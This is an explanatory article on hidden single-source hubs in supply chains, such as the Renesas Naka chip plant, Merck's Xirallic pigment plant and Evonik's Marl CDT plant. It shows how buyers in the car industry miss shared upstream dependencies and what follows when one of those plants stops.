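# Hidden single-source hubs in industrial supply chains

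## What a hidden single-source hub is and why buyers miss it

A hidden single-source hub is a plant or firm that many otherwise separate supply lines depend on, but whose importance the companies at the end of those lines have not recognised. Most of the best-known hubs make something small or cheap compared with the finished product, such as a chip that times fuel injection or a pigment for car paint. When a hub stops production, competing manufacturers that have never dealt with it can all be forced to stop within weeks. Much of the evidence comes from the car and electronics industries, where fires, earthquakes and trade disputes have repeatedly exposed such hubs since the 1990s. Hidden hubs are also relevant to whether an artificial intelligence system that mapped supply networks better than human planners would gain an advantage over them.

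### Tiers, sources and plants

Sasaki's *Disaster Management and JIT of Automobile Supply Chain* says a car has 30,000 to 40,000 components. (JIT is just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before the assembly line needs them.) The carmaker makes only a minority of these components and gets the rest through suppliers, which are grouped into tiers by their distance from the final assembler. A tier-1 supplier sells directly to the carmaker, often a large unit such as a transmission. A tier-2 supplier sells parts of that transmission to the tier-1 firm, a tier-3 supplier sells to tier 2, and so on back to the makers of raw materials. "Lower tiers" means all suppliers beyond tier 1.

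A supplier's tier number depends on the route its parts take to the buyer, so one company can be in more than one tier. In 2007 the Japanese firm Riken sold piston rings, the metal bands that seal an engine's pistons against its cylinders, directly to Mazda, which made it a tier-1 supplier. Riken was also a tier-2 supplier to Mazda because it sold seal rings to Jatco, which made transmissions for Mazda. Both kinds of ring came from the same plant in Kashiwazaki, on the Sea of Japan coast.

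A single source is the one supplier that a buyer uses for an item, by choice or habit, although others exist or could qualify. A sole source is the only supplier in the world able to make the item at the time. After a fire at a single source, the buyer can turn to another supplier, but the substitute must first pass qualification, the testing and approval that a part or production line needs before a buyer may use it. For a safety-critical part, this can take many months, and until then the buyer is about as stuck as one with a sole source.

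Buyers who count suppliers but not plants learn little about how safe their supply is. A supplier with ten factories may make a given part on only one line in one of them, and whether another factory can take over depends on the process. Fujimoto (2019), in *Conclusion and Practical Implications*, the closing chapter of a book on how Japanese industry recovers from disasters, roughly distinguishes shaping metal from making advanced chemicals or chips. Workers can move a mould or die from a damaged press to another machine, but a recipe for a high-performance chemical is harder to transfer because engineers must adjust it to each piece of equipment.

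### From pyramid to diamond

Japanese carmakers long pictured their suppliers as a pyramid. Each carmaker sat at the top of its own group of affiliated firms, a *keiretsu*, with tier 1 suppliers directly below it and more firms in each lower tier. In a true pyramid, a broken factory near the base hurts only one group. With suppliers arranged this way, it also seems sensible to avoid single sourcing in tier 1, work closely with the firms there, and rely on each tier to manage the next in the same way. Matsuo (2015) attributes this purchasing policy to Toyota in *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*.

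Many of these buyers actually had a diamond structure, a supply chain that widens through the first tiers and then narrows to a few shared suppliers further upstream, towards the raw materials. These upstream suppliers are called the lower tiers. Sasaki traces the Japanese version to the 1990s, when the collapse of the bubble economy and a strong yen pushed carmakers to move production abroad and buy more widely. Weaker lower-tier firms closed, while the survivors grew and sold to customers outside their old groups.

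Fujimoto attributes the narrowing to the economics of the parts. Some parts fit only one customer's product, so demand is too small to support two makers. Others need equipment so expensive that one plant running at an economical rate can supply the whole market. If a line must make ten million pieces a year to be economical and the world buys eight million, a second line makes no sense. Compact, valuable parts, as electronic parts tend to be, cost so little to ship that the supplier does best to serve every customer from one factory. Know-how that rivals cannot easily copy also limits the number of suppliers. Mergers can narrow supply further, as when the chip businesses of Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC ended up inside one company, Renesas.

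Concentrating production in this way isn't bad management, and Fujimoto warns fearful customers against making a supplier disperse its production if concentration keeps it competitive. But a buyer who assumes the supply chain is a pyramid can be badly wrong when production is concentrated, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose an assembler buys a control unit in equal shares from three tier-1 firms, and each firm depends on a chip plant with a 1% chance of failing in any given year. If each firm uses a different plant and the plants fail independently, the chance that all three firms lose their chip supply in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If all three buy from the same plant, the chance is 1%, which is ten thousand times higher. The assembler's records look identical in both cases, because they show only three suppliers with a contract and a third of the spending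 each.

| Plants behind the three tier-1 firms | Chance that all three firms stop in a given year | Chance that at least one stops |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate plants | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.97% |
| Two firms share a plant, the third has its own | 1 in 10,000 | 1.99% |
| All three share one plant | 1 in 100 | 1% |

The right-hand column shows the opposite trend, which people tend to overlook. The assembler with separate plants has trouble more often, because any of the three plants can fail. Averaged over many years, assuming every failure lasts equally long, the assembler loses the same share of its supply in every row. Sharing a plant doesn't add failures, but it concentrates the whole loss in one event. This is much worse for the assembler, because when only one of three suppliers drops out, the other two can run overtime.

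The figure of one in a million also assumes that the plants fail independently. If the three separate plants are in one region, and an earthquake with a yearly chance of one in a thousand would wreck them all, the yearly chance of losing all three is about one in a thousand. The risk for separate plants with a common hazard falls between the top and bottom rows of the table.

### Why one missing part stops the product

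A factory cannot make up for a missing brake valve with extra seats. The scarcest input sets the output. If a product needs *a*₁ units of the first part, *a*₂ of the second and so on, and the factory has *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on in hand, then

$$\text{output} = \min\left(\frac{x_1}{a_1}, \frac{x_2}{a_2}, \dots, \frac{x_n}{a_n}\right)$$

A four-cylinder car needs twelve piston rings. A carmaker with 2,400 rings and all the other parts for 1,000 cars can therefore build only 200, regardless of what a ring costs.

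In July 2007, an earthquake stopped Riken's Kashiwazaki plant. Riken had about half of the Japanese market for piston rings, and two other firms had the rest. By Sasaki's figures, Riken spent 1.2 billion yen on recovery, roughly ten million dollars at the time, and engineers from 25 carmakers and parts makers helped it restart production of its main products within a week. Even so, Japanese vehicle output that month was 876,220, about 100,000 fewer than in July 2006.

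The number of parts makes matters worse. If a product needs 1,000 parts and each has a 99.9% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000). With 30,000 parts, it is about one in eleven trillion. Car plants can run because real deliveries are far more dependable than that, people chase the late ones, and there is a little stock to fall back on. *The global supply-chain originating from Japan*, part of a white paper by Japan's economy ministry (METI), put the stocks of the country's car and car-parts makers at about 17 days of sales at the end of the 2009 financial year. That was the lowest figure among the main manufacturing industries and less than half the manufacturing average. Only about 11 of the 17 days consisted of materials and unfinished goods.

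Buying from fewer plants raises the chance of a complete delivery in this calculation. If the same 1,000 parts came from 100 plants, ten parts from each, and every plant were 99.9% dependable, that chance would rise from 37% to about 90%. Relying on a small number of plants is therefore not a problem in itself. The hub is a problem because it removes the backup that the buyer expected from signing three tier-1 firms.

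### Why buyers do not see the hub

McKinsey's *Supply chain risk pulse 2025* (2025), a survey of 100 companies, found that 95% had some visibility into risks at their tier-1 suppliers and 42% had some at tier 2 or beyond. Although 58% had mapped their tier-2 suppliers, fewer than half of those firms were in regular direct contact with them. Visibility into tier 2 had risen by 22 percentage points in a year, after several years of decline. McKinsey suspects that tariffs were the cause, since importers suddenly had to prove where their components came from. Cargo Insights, a trade publication, reports that in a larger survey of 2,805 organisations by the risk-management firm Achilles, only 6% claimed full visibility of tiers 2 and 3. Achilles sells such visibility, so its figure calls for some caution. Both surveys also rely on firms' own assessments, and firms may not know what they have missed.

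The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what the Department of Defense knows about its more than 200,000 suppliers. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) describes a five-year effort to trace the parts of the F-35 fighter jet. By April 2025, officials had country-of-origin data on the first- and second-tier suppliers for 30,000 of some 40,000 parts. But they estimated that they had covered under 10% of all the firms supplying components and raw materials for those parts. The government's main procurement database listed the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 F-35 contracts. The department learned from its prime contractor that some of the jets contained Chinese magnets.

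The simplest reason for the gap is that an assembler has contracts only with its tier-1 suppliers. It can require them to disclose information, but it has no agreement with the firms behind them. Toyota has about 400 tier-1 suppliers in Japan and many thousands behind them, and Fujimoto notes that the lower-tier firms owed Toyota no information at all. Many did not know that their products ended up in Toyota cars. When the Pentagon's logistics agency had a contractor survey 63 suppliers about their sources, 22 declined or never replied, and only five had sent complete answers by the time of the audit. Ammunition is an exception. US Army officials told GAO that they have much more information about that supply chain because the department develops the designs itself and owns the data rights.

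Suppliers also have good reasons not to disclose their sources. A tier-1 firm that names its source makes it easier for the customer to buy direct or work out the firm's margin. Suppliers told the logistics agency that their reasons included the extra work and an unwillingness to share proprietary information, and companies in McKinsey's survey complained that tier-1 suppliers were reluctant to introduce them to tier 2. Disclosure can also be expensive. According to a defence official, the discovery of the Chinese magnets led to six-month stoppages in F-35 production in 2023 and 2024, during which the department stopped paying the contractor. That gave other suppliers a reason not to look too closely at their own sources.

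Purchasing departments also have limited staff and tend to give their time to the suppliers they spend the most on, so a part worth a few cents gets little attention. Yet researchers working with Ford found that spending at a supplier is a poor guide to the damage its loss would do. *Unlocking Supply Chain Economic Value Through Multi-Tier Supplier Network Visibility* (2026), an MIT study, argues that firms that see only their direct (tier 1) suppliers misplace their budgets for reducing risk because they underestimate how far a failure upstream would spread.

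Even if a buyer overcomes these obstacles and maps its supply chain, the map starts going out of date immediately because suppliers switch sources without telling anyone two tiers away. If one in ten supply links changes each year, a recorded chain of four links has only a 66% chance of being correct a year later. Suppliers also change owners. Officials visiting the F-35 assembly line found Chinese-made robotic arms from a German manufacturer that now had a Chinese owner. Commercial mapping tools make mistakes too. The US Air Force tested three in 2024 and judged their results 60 to 70% accurate, with some suppliers missing and some risks reported where none existed.

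Buyers may also lack the incentive to map their supply chains. Suppose tracing a chain down to its hub costs $3 million and would save each of five rival carmakers $1 million. Together they would gain by paying for it, but none would do it alone, and each would prefer that another went first. This makes mapping a public good, assuming that whoever finds the hub tells the others. A carmaker that kept the discovery to itself could stock up before the others found out, and part of its gain would come at their expense.

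### Who knew, and what could they have done?

Depending on one plant and not knowing about that plant are separate problems. Fujimoto and Park (2014), in *Balancing supply chain competitiveness and robustness through “virtual dual sourcing”*, treat them separately, asking manufacturers to judge weak links by dependence, visibility, substitutability and portability (how easily production can move elsewhere). A buyer may depend on a plant it has never heard of, or on one that its engineers visit every month. Every hub failure therefore raises the questions of who knew about the hub beforehand and what they could have done with that knowledge.

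A hub can be hidden because the buyer does not know the supplier exists, or because the supplier's name is in the buyer's files but nobody there has noticed how much depends on it. Matsuo writes that after the 2011 earthquake in north-eastern Japan, some of the bottlenecks turned out to be famous firms, but many were small specialists with a high share of an obscure market. One was Fujikura Rubber, a company with 1,333 employees whose rubber parts went into some Toyota models. The general public heard of it only when those parts ran short. Toyota at the time did not generally track suppliers from tier 3 onwards. A company can also know a fact without acting on it, and Matsuo doubts that everyone at Toyota was unaware of its dependence on Renesas.

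A buyer that depends on a hub can hold more stock, qualify a second source, redesign the product around a more common part, or help the plant withstand the next earthquake. If the hub is a sole source, there is no second supplier to qualify, and redesign may take years, so the buyer is mostly left with holding stock. Each of these options costs money every year, and the disaster may never come, so a buyer can know about a hub and reasonably decide to accept the risk.

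Toyota knowingly relied on a single supplier, Aisin Seiki, for most of its supply of several brake components. Aisin was a tier-1 supplier, so Toyota didn't need a supply map to find the dependence. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the Aisin plant that made 80 to 90% of Toyota's supply of these parts, and 22 of Toyota's 30 assembly lines stopped for three days. Other firms in Toyota's network quickly took over production, and within six days Toyota was running almost normally. A Toyota official said the company had "relearned that our system works." Toyota considered adding a permanent second supplier after the fire, but found the cost too high and stayed with one.

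## The Renesas microcontroller plant after the 2011 earthquake

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake in north-eastern Japan stopped production at Renesas Electronics' Naka plant, about 120 kilometres north of Tokyo. Renesas, a Japanese chip company, made microcontrollers there, small programmable chips that each run one function of a machine, such as fuel injection. A car of the time contained about 50 of them. Toyota had recovered quickly from the Aisin fire because other firms could make the missing brake parts, but other firms could not copy Naka's chips in days or even weeks.

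Toyota got most of these chips inside complete electronic control systems, which it bought from tier-1 suppliers, above all from Denso, a parts maker in its own group. Over the years it had spread these purchases more widely. Matsuo, whose study is the main account of the case, reports that Toyota's dependence on Denso fell from 74.0% in 1992 to 43.6% in 2007. After the earthquake it emerged that all the tier-1 suppliers bought the same microcontrollers from Renesas, which made them only at Naka. Honda's suppliers, Denso, Keihin and Hitachi Automotive Systems, also all used these chips. Toyota's diversification had limited what it would lose if Denso stopped production, but gave it no protection against a stoppage at Naka.

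### The search for missing parts

Most of Toyota's Japanese assembly plants are around Nagoya and on the southern island of Kyushu, and the earthquake did not damage them. Toyota still closed all its domestic plants for two weeks. It lacked parts and did not know which others it would lack after restarting, because it could see supply only as far as tier 2. It took a week to list 500 parts, from 200 locations, that would be hard to obtain. The number of missing parts fell to 150 in April and 30 in May. All 17 domestic plants were running again by 18 April, but at half their normal rate.

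Other published counts of the affected parts run as high as 1,500, largely because they measure different things. Matsuo's 500 are parts in short supply. Schmitt's *Japanese Parts Paralysis* (2011) relayed a similar figure in late March of at least 500 items, mostly electronic and rubber parts. Reuters' *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, written ten years later, reports more than 1,200 parts and materials that Toyota thought the disaster might affect and, separately, 500 priority items whose future supply it wanted to secure. Bloomberg Businessweek reported about 1,500 parts for which Toyota wanted alternatives. The trade publication WardsAuto counted 500 suppliers with damaged facilities, more than 300 of which served Toyota directly or indirectly.

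The week Toyota needed for its list was only the start of the search. Fortune (2016) reports that Toyota spent weeks finding out what had happened to its suppliers. *Japanese Automakers Facing New Challenges in Decade Since Earthquake* (Schreffler, 2021) cites the Japanese parts makers' association, which said carmakers needed three months to investigate and begin making adjustments.

### How much depended on Naka

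By Matsuo's figures, Renesas had 44% of the world market for automotive microcontrollers, and the Naka plant alone accounted for 20%. WardsAuto puts Naka's share of the car industry's microprocessors at a quarter. Naka had 15% of Renesas's production capacity and made a little under 20% of its microcontrollers and system chips, according to a letter to customers from the company's president, Akao, in *Renesas updates on Japanese manufacturing*. These two shares cover chips for phones and other products as well as cars. If Matsuo's market shares are right, Naka made about 45% of Renesas's automotive microcontrollers (20 divided by 44), so its share of capacity greatly understated its importance to carmakers.

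Losing a fifth of world supply could stop far more than a fifth of car production, because a car with 50 microcontrollers needs all 50. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of coming from Naka, only about one car in 70,000 would contain none (0.8 to the power of 50). In practice, chips are not spread at random. A carmaker tends to use the same families of chips across many models, so some makers will have had far fewer Naka chips than the calculation implies and others far more.

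The table shows domestic car output in 2011 compared with the same month of 2010, from the industry data in Matsuo's study.

| Month | Toyota | Honda | Nissan | All Japanese makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | −62.7% | −62.9% | −52.4% | −57.3% |
| April | −78.4% | −81.0% | −48.7% | −60.1% |
| May | −54.4% | −53.4% | +0.8% | −30.9% |
| June | −15.9% | −50.6% | +1.9% | −13.9% |
| July | −12.5% | −18.5% | +15.3% | −8.9% |
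| August | +11.9% | −17.2% | −2.5% | +1.8% |
| September | +1.2% | −21.2% | −6.7% | −4.5% |

Matsuo estimates from these figures that Nissan recovered in two months, Toyota in three and Honda in four, and suggests that the shared source behind the tier 1 suppliers may explain the difference. The order of the three companies is clear enough, but the exact times depend on what counts as recovery, since Toyota did not pass its 2010 level until August and Honda did not until October.

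The explanation is only suggestive, because three companies are a very small sample and they differed in other ways. WardsAuto lists every carmaker in Japan among Naka's customers, so Nissan depended on the plant too, and Matsuo gives no breakdown of Nissan's suppliers to compare with Honda's. WardsAuto attributes Toyota's unusual difficulty to the size of its range, some 70 models in three or four grades each, which would mean more distinct parts to track down.

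The timing also suggests that Naka was not the main cause of the losses in the first weeks. Akao estimated in late March that finished and half-finished chips would cover about 70% of the orders due from Naka by the end of May. Yet Toyota's April output was down 78%. By June it was down only 16%, although Naka's restarted lines would not ship chips until August. Unless carmakers were already rationing their chips in April, other shortages must have caused much of the early loss. Electronics seem to have been the hardest problem to solve. Takeshi Uchiyamada, a Toyota executive vice president, told WardsAuto that "in the end, our biggest problem was electronics", referring to Renesas.

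For the same reason, nobody can attribute all the losses from the disaster to one chip plant. The US Department of Energy's *Japan's Earthquake and Tsunami Resulted in Major Losses for Japanese Automakers* (2012) lists the output that each company reported losing by the end of March 2012: 980,000 vehicles at Toyota, 446,000 at Honda and 55,000 at Nissan. These figures include all the effects of the earthquake and tsunami.

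### Rebuilding the plant

The earthquake brought down parts of Naka's walls and ceilings and wholly or partly wrecked hundreds of precision machines. People could walk in street shoes into clean rooms built to keep out dust. On 21 March, Renesas expected to restart mass production at the beginning of September. Because a chip takes about two months to make, customers would have waited until November for deliveries. The plant actually resumed partial production on 1 June and began shipping on 1 August.

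Up to 2,500 people a day came from other companies to help, and work continued around the clock. For *Social Capital, Sense-Making and Recovery from Disaster* (2014), Olcott and Oliver interviewed managers at Renesas, Denso and three other affected companies between May and August 2011, while the recovery was still under way. Renesas told them it estimated that outsiders had contributed about 80,000 working days and that between 200 and 400 companies had taken part. The companies helped without contracts and left the question of who would pay until later.

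Many of the helpers knew nothing about making chips, so Renesas engineers first taught them what particles are and why a chip plant needs clean rooms. Representatives of the companies that had sent people worked together in one large room, a Toyota practice, with each team's task and progress written on the walls. They decided which skills the next phase needed, and their companies sent electricians, builders or equipment engineers to match.

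Accounts of the case usually credit this effort with cutting the repair from six months to three, but the estimate had probably fallen by about two months before outside help arrived. Two weeks after the earthquake, Renesas was already forecasting a July restart, and said this was mainly because an inspection had found the clean room and production facilities usable. Olcott and Oliver date the first outside help to 17 days after the earthquake, because the site had no electricity until then. Renesas may, however, have based the July forecast partly on help that other companies had already promised.

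According to Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011), Renesas also shifted some production to factories in Singapore and Taiwan, and offered some customers a more capable microcontroller when it could not supply the exact one. But in June, three months after the earthquake, other factories were replacing only 10% of Naka's former capacity, and Renesas expected them to reach 50% by October. According to Fujimoto, about half of Naka's products moved to other Japanese sites. Many of the plant's chips therefore had a sole source in the spring of 2011, even though other factories could start making them by the autumn.

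### Why there was no second source

Carmakers demand much more of a chip than makers of consumer electronics do, according to a Denso director's comparison that Matsuo includes in his study. An automotive chip has to work at temperatures from −40 to 175 °C, against 0 to 125 °C for a consumer chip, withstand ten times the vibration, and last 20 years instead of ten. Carmakers tolerate about one defect per million chips, against 200 per million for consumer chips. With 50 chips in a car, one defect per million means a faulty chip, possibly in the brakes, in about one car in 20,000. At the consumer rate, it would be one car in 100.

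Buyers usually certify the production line as well as the chip, and Renesas cannot easily change the machines or the recipe after that. Matsuo cites a suggestion that line certification lengthened the recovery in 2011, so the practice may have hurt the buyers.

Software ties the buyer to a chip even more closely. Denso and its competitors write their own programs for each microcontroller, and a program written for one company's chip has to be rewritten to run on another's. Even when the rewritten program gives the same commands, the new chip may take a different time to sense a condition, work out a response and send it. In an engine running at 6,000 revolutions a minute, the crankshaft turns 36 degrees in a thousandth of a second, so a delay of only a ten-thousandth of a second would shift fuel injection by 3.6 degrees. Engineers would have to retune the whole system and show that it was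 still safe.

A second chip from a different maker would therefore have needed its own program, tuning and qualification, even though it did the same job. Matsuo thinks that buyers could not justify the expense, and that the practical backup would have been the same chip from a second factory, which Renesas would have had to arrange. Chip companies often used outside foundries, which manufacture chips that others have designed. In 2009 Texas Instruments got 55% of its production from them and Renesas 10 to 20%. But the foundries did not make automotive microcontrollers, and a foundry that converted a line to automotive standards might have found that line too expensive to use for anything else. Renesas also had little money for spare capacity. By Matsuo's figures, it lost about $5.7 billion over the three financial years to March 2011.

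The merger that created Renesas Electronics had made the problem worse. In 2003, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric combined their chip divisions into Renesas Technology. In April 2010, less than a year before the earthquake, Renesas Technology merged with NEC Electronics. Matsuo believes these two were among the few companies able to meet the carmakers' quality standard, so the merger turned two possible suppliers into one. The new company held 44% of the market, twice the share of its nearest competitor, Freescale.

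The merger did not make Naka bigger. It left Renesas with ten Japanese factories that processed silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, but the company could not easily move a chip's production from a former Hitachi plant like Naka to a former NEC plant. The factories had come from three companies, so they used different wafer sizes and processes, and their engineers had different know-how. Renesas also still sold all three companies' product lines, about 100,000 different items, compared with 40,000 at foreign chip makers of similar size. Setting up a second factory for a chip has a large fixed cost, which is harder to recover when a company sells more variants and makes fewer of each.

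### Why Aisin's brake valves were easier to replace

After the 1997 fire, Toyota lacked proportioning valves, which limit pressure on the rear brakes to help prevent skidding. Each valve was about the size of a cigarette packet and cost 770 to 1,400 yen. Aisin made 32,500 a day in more than 100 main types, and Toyota had two or three days' stock. Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997), in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, interviewed managers at six of the companies involved less than two months after the fire. Aisin set up an emergency unit while the production lines were still burning, and the next day it began faxing drawings to other firms. Sixty-two of them set about making valves, including the sewing-machine maker Brother, which had never made a car part. By this account, the first valves came off a substitute line three days after the fire.

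In *The Benefits and Constraints of Temporary Sourcing Diversification in Supply Chain Disruption* (2014), Whitney, Luo and Heller, who visited Aisin years later, date the first acceptable valves from outside firms to 7 February, six days after the fire, and say these firms never supplied more than about 30% of what Aisin needed. Nishiguchi and Beaudet put Aisin's own share at under 10% about two weeks after the fire and at 60% by mid-March. The figures may differ partly because Whitney and colleagues count production inside Aisin's group companies as Aisin's own. Whichever figures are more accurate, firms without Aisin's special machines were making usable valves within days.

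They could do so because the fire had destroyed only one step, the drilling of holes in metal castings. Aisin still had its supply of castings and its assembly area. A competent machine shop could read the drawings and drill the holes with general-purpose tools, though more slowly and at greater cost, and Aisin then inspected and assembled the parts. At Naka, by contrast, engineers have to align each chip's circuit pattern to within far less than a thousandth of a millimetre. They have to repeat the adjustment for each additional machine, as with the chemical recipes that Fujimoto contrasts with moulds and dies.

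Toyota's belief after 1997 that its system worked was based on Aisin's valves, which were probably easier to replace than most car parts. Matsuo says that other suppliers in Toyota's network also took over production in the 2007 Riken stoppage, but Whitney and colleagues, who interviewed managers at Riken, found that nobody else made the missing piston rings. Engineers design a ring together with its engine over about three years, and even another maker of piston rings could not produce a working substitute at short notice. Riken's quick restart therefore depended on repairing its own machines, and Whitney and colleagues warn that a magnitude 9 earthquake might have damaged them beyond repair.

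### Did the buyers know?

Matsuo doubts that Toyota was unaware of its dependence on Renesas, even though Renesas could be as far down the supply chain as tier 4 or 5. He thinks Denso, at least, must have known. In his view, the companies did not address the risk because they demanded high quality, wanted low prices and wanted to avoid the cost of writing software twice.

This is an inference from how the industry works, and Matsuo acknowledges that he had no account from Toyota. He had advised Renesas and its predecessors for ten years, until March 2010, so he had expert knowledge of the chips but may also have shared the supplier's view of who was responsible.

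Some independent evidence supports him. Toyota opened its own semiconductor plant in 1989 and designed and made microcontrollers there for three decades. Engineers and suppliers told Reuters that the company had a long-standing policy of understanding all the technology in its cars instead of buying "black boxes". Line certification is stronger evidence, because a company that has certified a production line at Naka must know that its chips come from there.

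But that company was the direct buyer of the chips, and it knew only about its own purchases. Denso could know that it relied on Naka without knowing that Keihin did too. Toyota or Honda would have had to ask every tier-1 supplier which factory made each chip, then compare the answers, to discover that they all depended on the same plant. Renesas could see from its order books that many customers relied on Naka, but not necessarily which cars used the chips. A manager at Mitsubishi Electric, another customer, told Olcott and Oliver that "it wasn't just one supplier, it was one factory", but this was after the earthquake, so it doesn't show that anyone had put the facts together before.

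Much of the evidence on the other side concerns different products. Toyota generally knew its suppliers only down to tier 2, and Olcott and Oliver describe even the second and third tiers as almost invisible to carmakers. Fujimoto says that this gap significantly delayed Toyota's first rescue efforts, and Toyota later built a supplier database to correct it. Four weeks after the earthquake, an analyst told WardsAuto that Toyota was only just learning the names of its tier-4 and tier-5 suppliers, but he was talking about chemicals and resins. Schreffler's similar report about Toyota and Honda also concerns these materials. Toyota could easily have known Renesas well without having heard of a firm that supplied a resin. Most likely, many companies had Naka's name in their files, but few people, if any, had worked out its full importance as a hub.

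Matsuo's cost argument explains the lack of a second source better than the lack of stock. The restarted lines made their first shipments 143 days after the earthquake, so about five months' worth of chips would have covered the gap. If the microcontrollers in each car cost $100 and Toyota built three million cars a year in Japan, five months' stock would cost $125 million, and holding it would cost $12.5 million a year at 10% for capital and storage. Toyota's reported costs from the disaster were $3.26 billion. If the stock had saved a tenth of that, it would have paid for itself even if such a stoppage came only once in 26 years. The $100 figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out chips that go out of date in storage. Still, it suggests that a buyer who had understood its dependence on the plant could have afforded some protection without a second factory. After the earthquake, Renesas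 urged its customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months of chips.

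## Xirallic pigment and nylon-12: speciality chemicals made in one plant

The earthquake that stopped the Naka plant also stopped the world's only production of Xirallic, a pigment that makes car paint glitter. Xirallic consists of aluminium oxide flakes, which reflect light differently from the ground mica in conventional pearl pigments. The German company Merck KGaA made it at Onahama, on Japan's Pacific coast, and shipped it to paint makers such as BASF. The paint makers sold their paint to Ford, Chrysler, General Motors, Toyota, BMW and others, so Merck was a tier-2 supplier to most of the world's large carmakers.

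Merck opened the Onahama site in 1984. *Pigments Born in Fukushima Coloring the World* (Government of Japan, 2015) lists Merck's reasons for choosing it as skilled labour, plentiful water, easy access to Tokyo and strong local support. Merck's researchers in Japan later developed and patented Xirallic. The trade publication Just Auto dates the Xirallic plant to 2000 and says Merck had since expanded it twice, so Merck met rising demand by enlarging the same plant. This fits Fujimoto's account of compact, valuable products that are cheap to ship and hard to copy. Merck later said it made a newer pigment, Meoxal, only at Onahama because the quantities were small, and this was probably also why it made Xirallic only there in its early years.

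### Fifty-eight days without Xirallic

Production stopped on 11 March 2011. Repairs began on 4 April and the plant restarted on 8 May, ahead of schedule, with normal output expected in June, according to ChemEurope's *Merck Resumes Xirallic Production in Japan* (2011). The plant was idle for 58 days, including 24 before repairs began.

The earthquake damaged some equipment, but this explains only part of the delay. The earthquake also cut off power and water, and C&I's *In the aftermath of the Japanese quake* (2011) attributes the closure mainly to the loss of these utilities and to the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, 57 kilometres to the north. Merck denied that radiation was the reason. It told Just Auto in April that some employees' homes were damaged and that fuel shortages made it hard for them to get to work. An early news report that Merck had evacuated the plant seems to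 conflict with the company's later statement that the site was outside the evacuation zone.

A second production line at Onahama would have done little to solve any of these problems, because it would have needed the same water, power and staff. Merck had also kept its main stock of the pigment at the factory, according to wheelsdealers' *Pigment maker's lesson from Japan quake* (2013).

By late March, Chrysler was restricting orders in ten colours, including two blacks and three reds. Ford dealers could not order F-150 pickups and several other large models in "tuxedo black", and Ford was also limiting three reds. A Toyota spokesman said in CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011) that the company used Xirallic but had not restricted orders as far as he knew. Just Auto, however, reported in April that both Toyota and General Motors had stopped taking orders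 in certain colours. Toyota may have changed its policy in between.

The shortage also affected car repairers. Autosphere's *The Impact of a Natural Disaster on Automotive Paintwork* (2024) reports that for a time they could not order the pigment for their own mixing systems. Distributors mixed the colours and sent them out instead, so that scarce pigment did not sit unused on workshop shelves. It also reports that Hyundai replaced Xirallic with conventional pearl pigments, which looked very different.

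### Irreplaceable but not essential

Xirallic was irreplaceable in the spring of 2011, because only one plant made it and nothing else looked quite the same. But carmakers could do without it by painting cars other colours. Ford and Chrysler both said the shortage would limit the choice of colours but not the number of vehicles they built.

A product's scarcest input limits how many can be made, so the shortage of Xirallic limited the output of tuxedo-black pickups, but not of pickups in general. Suppose a quarter of a pickup's buyers want that black and one in five of them refuses any other colour. The carmaker then loses 5% of the pickup's sales while the pigment is missing, whereas it would lose all of them without a microcontroller for the engine. The loss from the missing colour may be smaller than 5% if rival carmakers use the same pigment, because disappointed buyers cannot easily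 find the same effect elsewhere.

Sheffi and Lynn (2014), in *Systemic Supply Chain Risk*, cite the disruption to the pigment's supply as one that was not systemic. They define a systemic disruption as a widespread, lasting shortage of a product with no substitutes. By this test, even the loss of Japanese car production in 2011 did not qualify, because other carmakers could have filled the gap. Such substitution helps car buyers but not the manufacturers that cannot build cars.

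Merck eventually removed its dependence on Onahama. In March 2011 its spokesman said moving production would be difficult, but by May the company was planning to add capacity in Germany by the end of the year. By July 2013 its Gernsheim plant was making Xirallic as a backup, and Merck was storing the pigment in Japan, Germany and the US state of Georgia. For Meoxal, which was still new and had small sales, Merck relied on stock at the same three sites instead of a second plant. The stock would last several months, enough to cover a closure like the one in 2011.

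Merck KGaA sold its pigment business in July 2025 to Global New Material International, one of the largest makers of pearlescent pigments. A supply map that still lists Merck as the source of Xirallic is therefore out of date.

### Hydrogen peroxide and the other shortages of 2011

Carmakers short of Xirallic could offer customers another colour, but chipmakers short of hydrogen peroxide had no such option. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's *For nano-level cleansing* explains that they use a very pure form of it to wash dust and foreign matter off chips and to etch away layers of a chip's surface. The company was Japan's largest producer of hydrogen peroxide, and it lost 104,000 tonnes of yearly capacity at Kashima, north-east of Tokyo, in the earthquake. Matsuo lists hydrogen peroxide among many materials affected by the disaster, along with copper foil, barium carbonate and the gas nitrogen trifluoride.

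The shortage also reached factories far from the earthquake. Sumitomo had to close a plant at Ehime, in western Japan, because it lacked hydrogen peroxide to make caprolactam, an ingredient of another kind of nylon. C&I expected the plant to restart quickly once supplies improved.

Unlike Xirallic, hydrogen peroxide was essential to its users and available from more than one producer. South Korean chemical companies were already raising output to help Japan by early April, according to Industrial Info Resources' *South Korea to Increase Exports to Japan* (2011). But chipmakers needed a sufficiently pure grade, so they may not have been able to use all of the extra supply.

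### The explosion at Marl

On 31 March 2012, a tank of butadiene, a highly flammable gas, exploded at a plant in Marl, Germany, and killed two workers. Evonik Industries, a German chemical company, made cyclododecatriene (CDT) at the plant. Manufacturers convert CDT into laurolactam and then into nylon-12 (PA-12), a plastic that resists chemicals, wear and repeated bending. Most passenger cars at the time had nylon-12 in their fuel and brake lines.

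Evonik made about half of the world's CDT and about a quarter of its nylon-12, according to Gardner Business Media's *Carmakers Agree to Fast-Track Tests of Resin Substitutes*. It also sold CDT to rival nylon-12 makers, Automotive World reported. If all CDT went into nylon-12, about half the world's nylon-12 would have depended on Evonik's Marl plant, and half of that would have been sold by other companies. The real figures will differ, because CDT also goes into flame retardants, fragrances and adhesives. But a carmaker that bought from two nylon-12 producers could still have depended on one CDT plant, as Toyota's and Honda's tier-1 suppliers had all depended on Naka.

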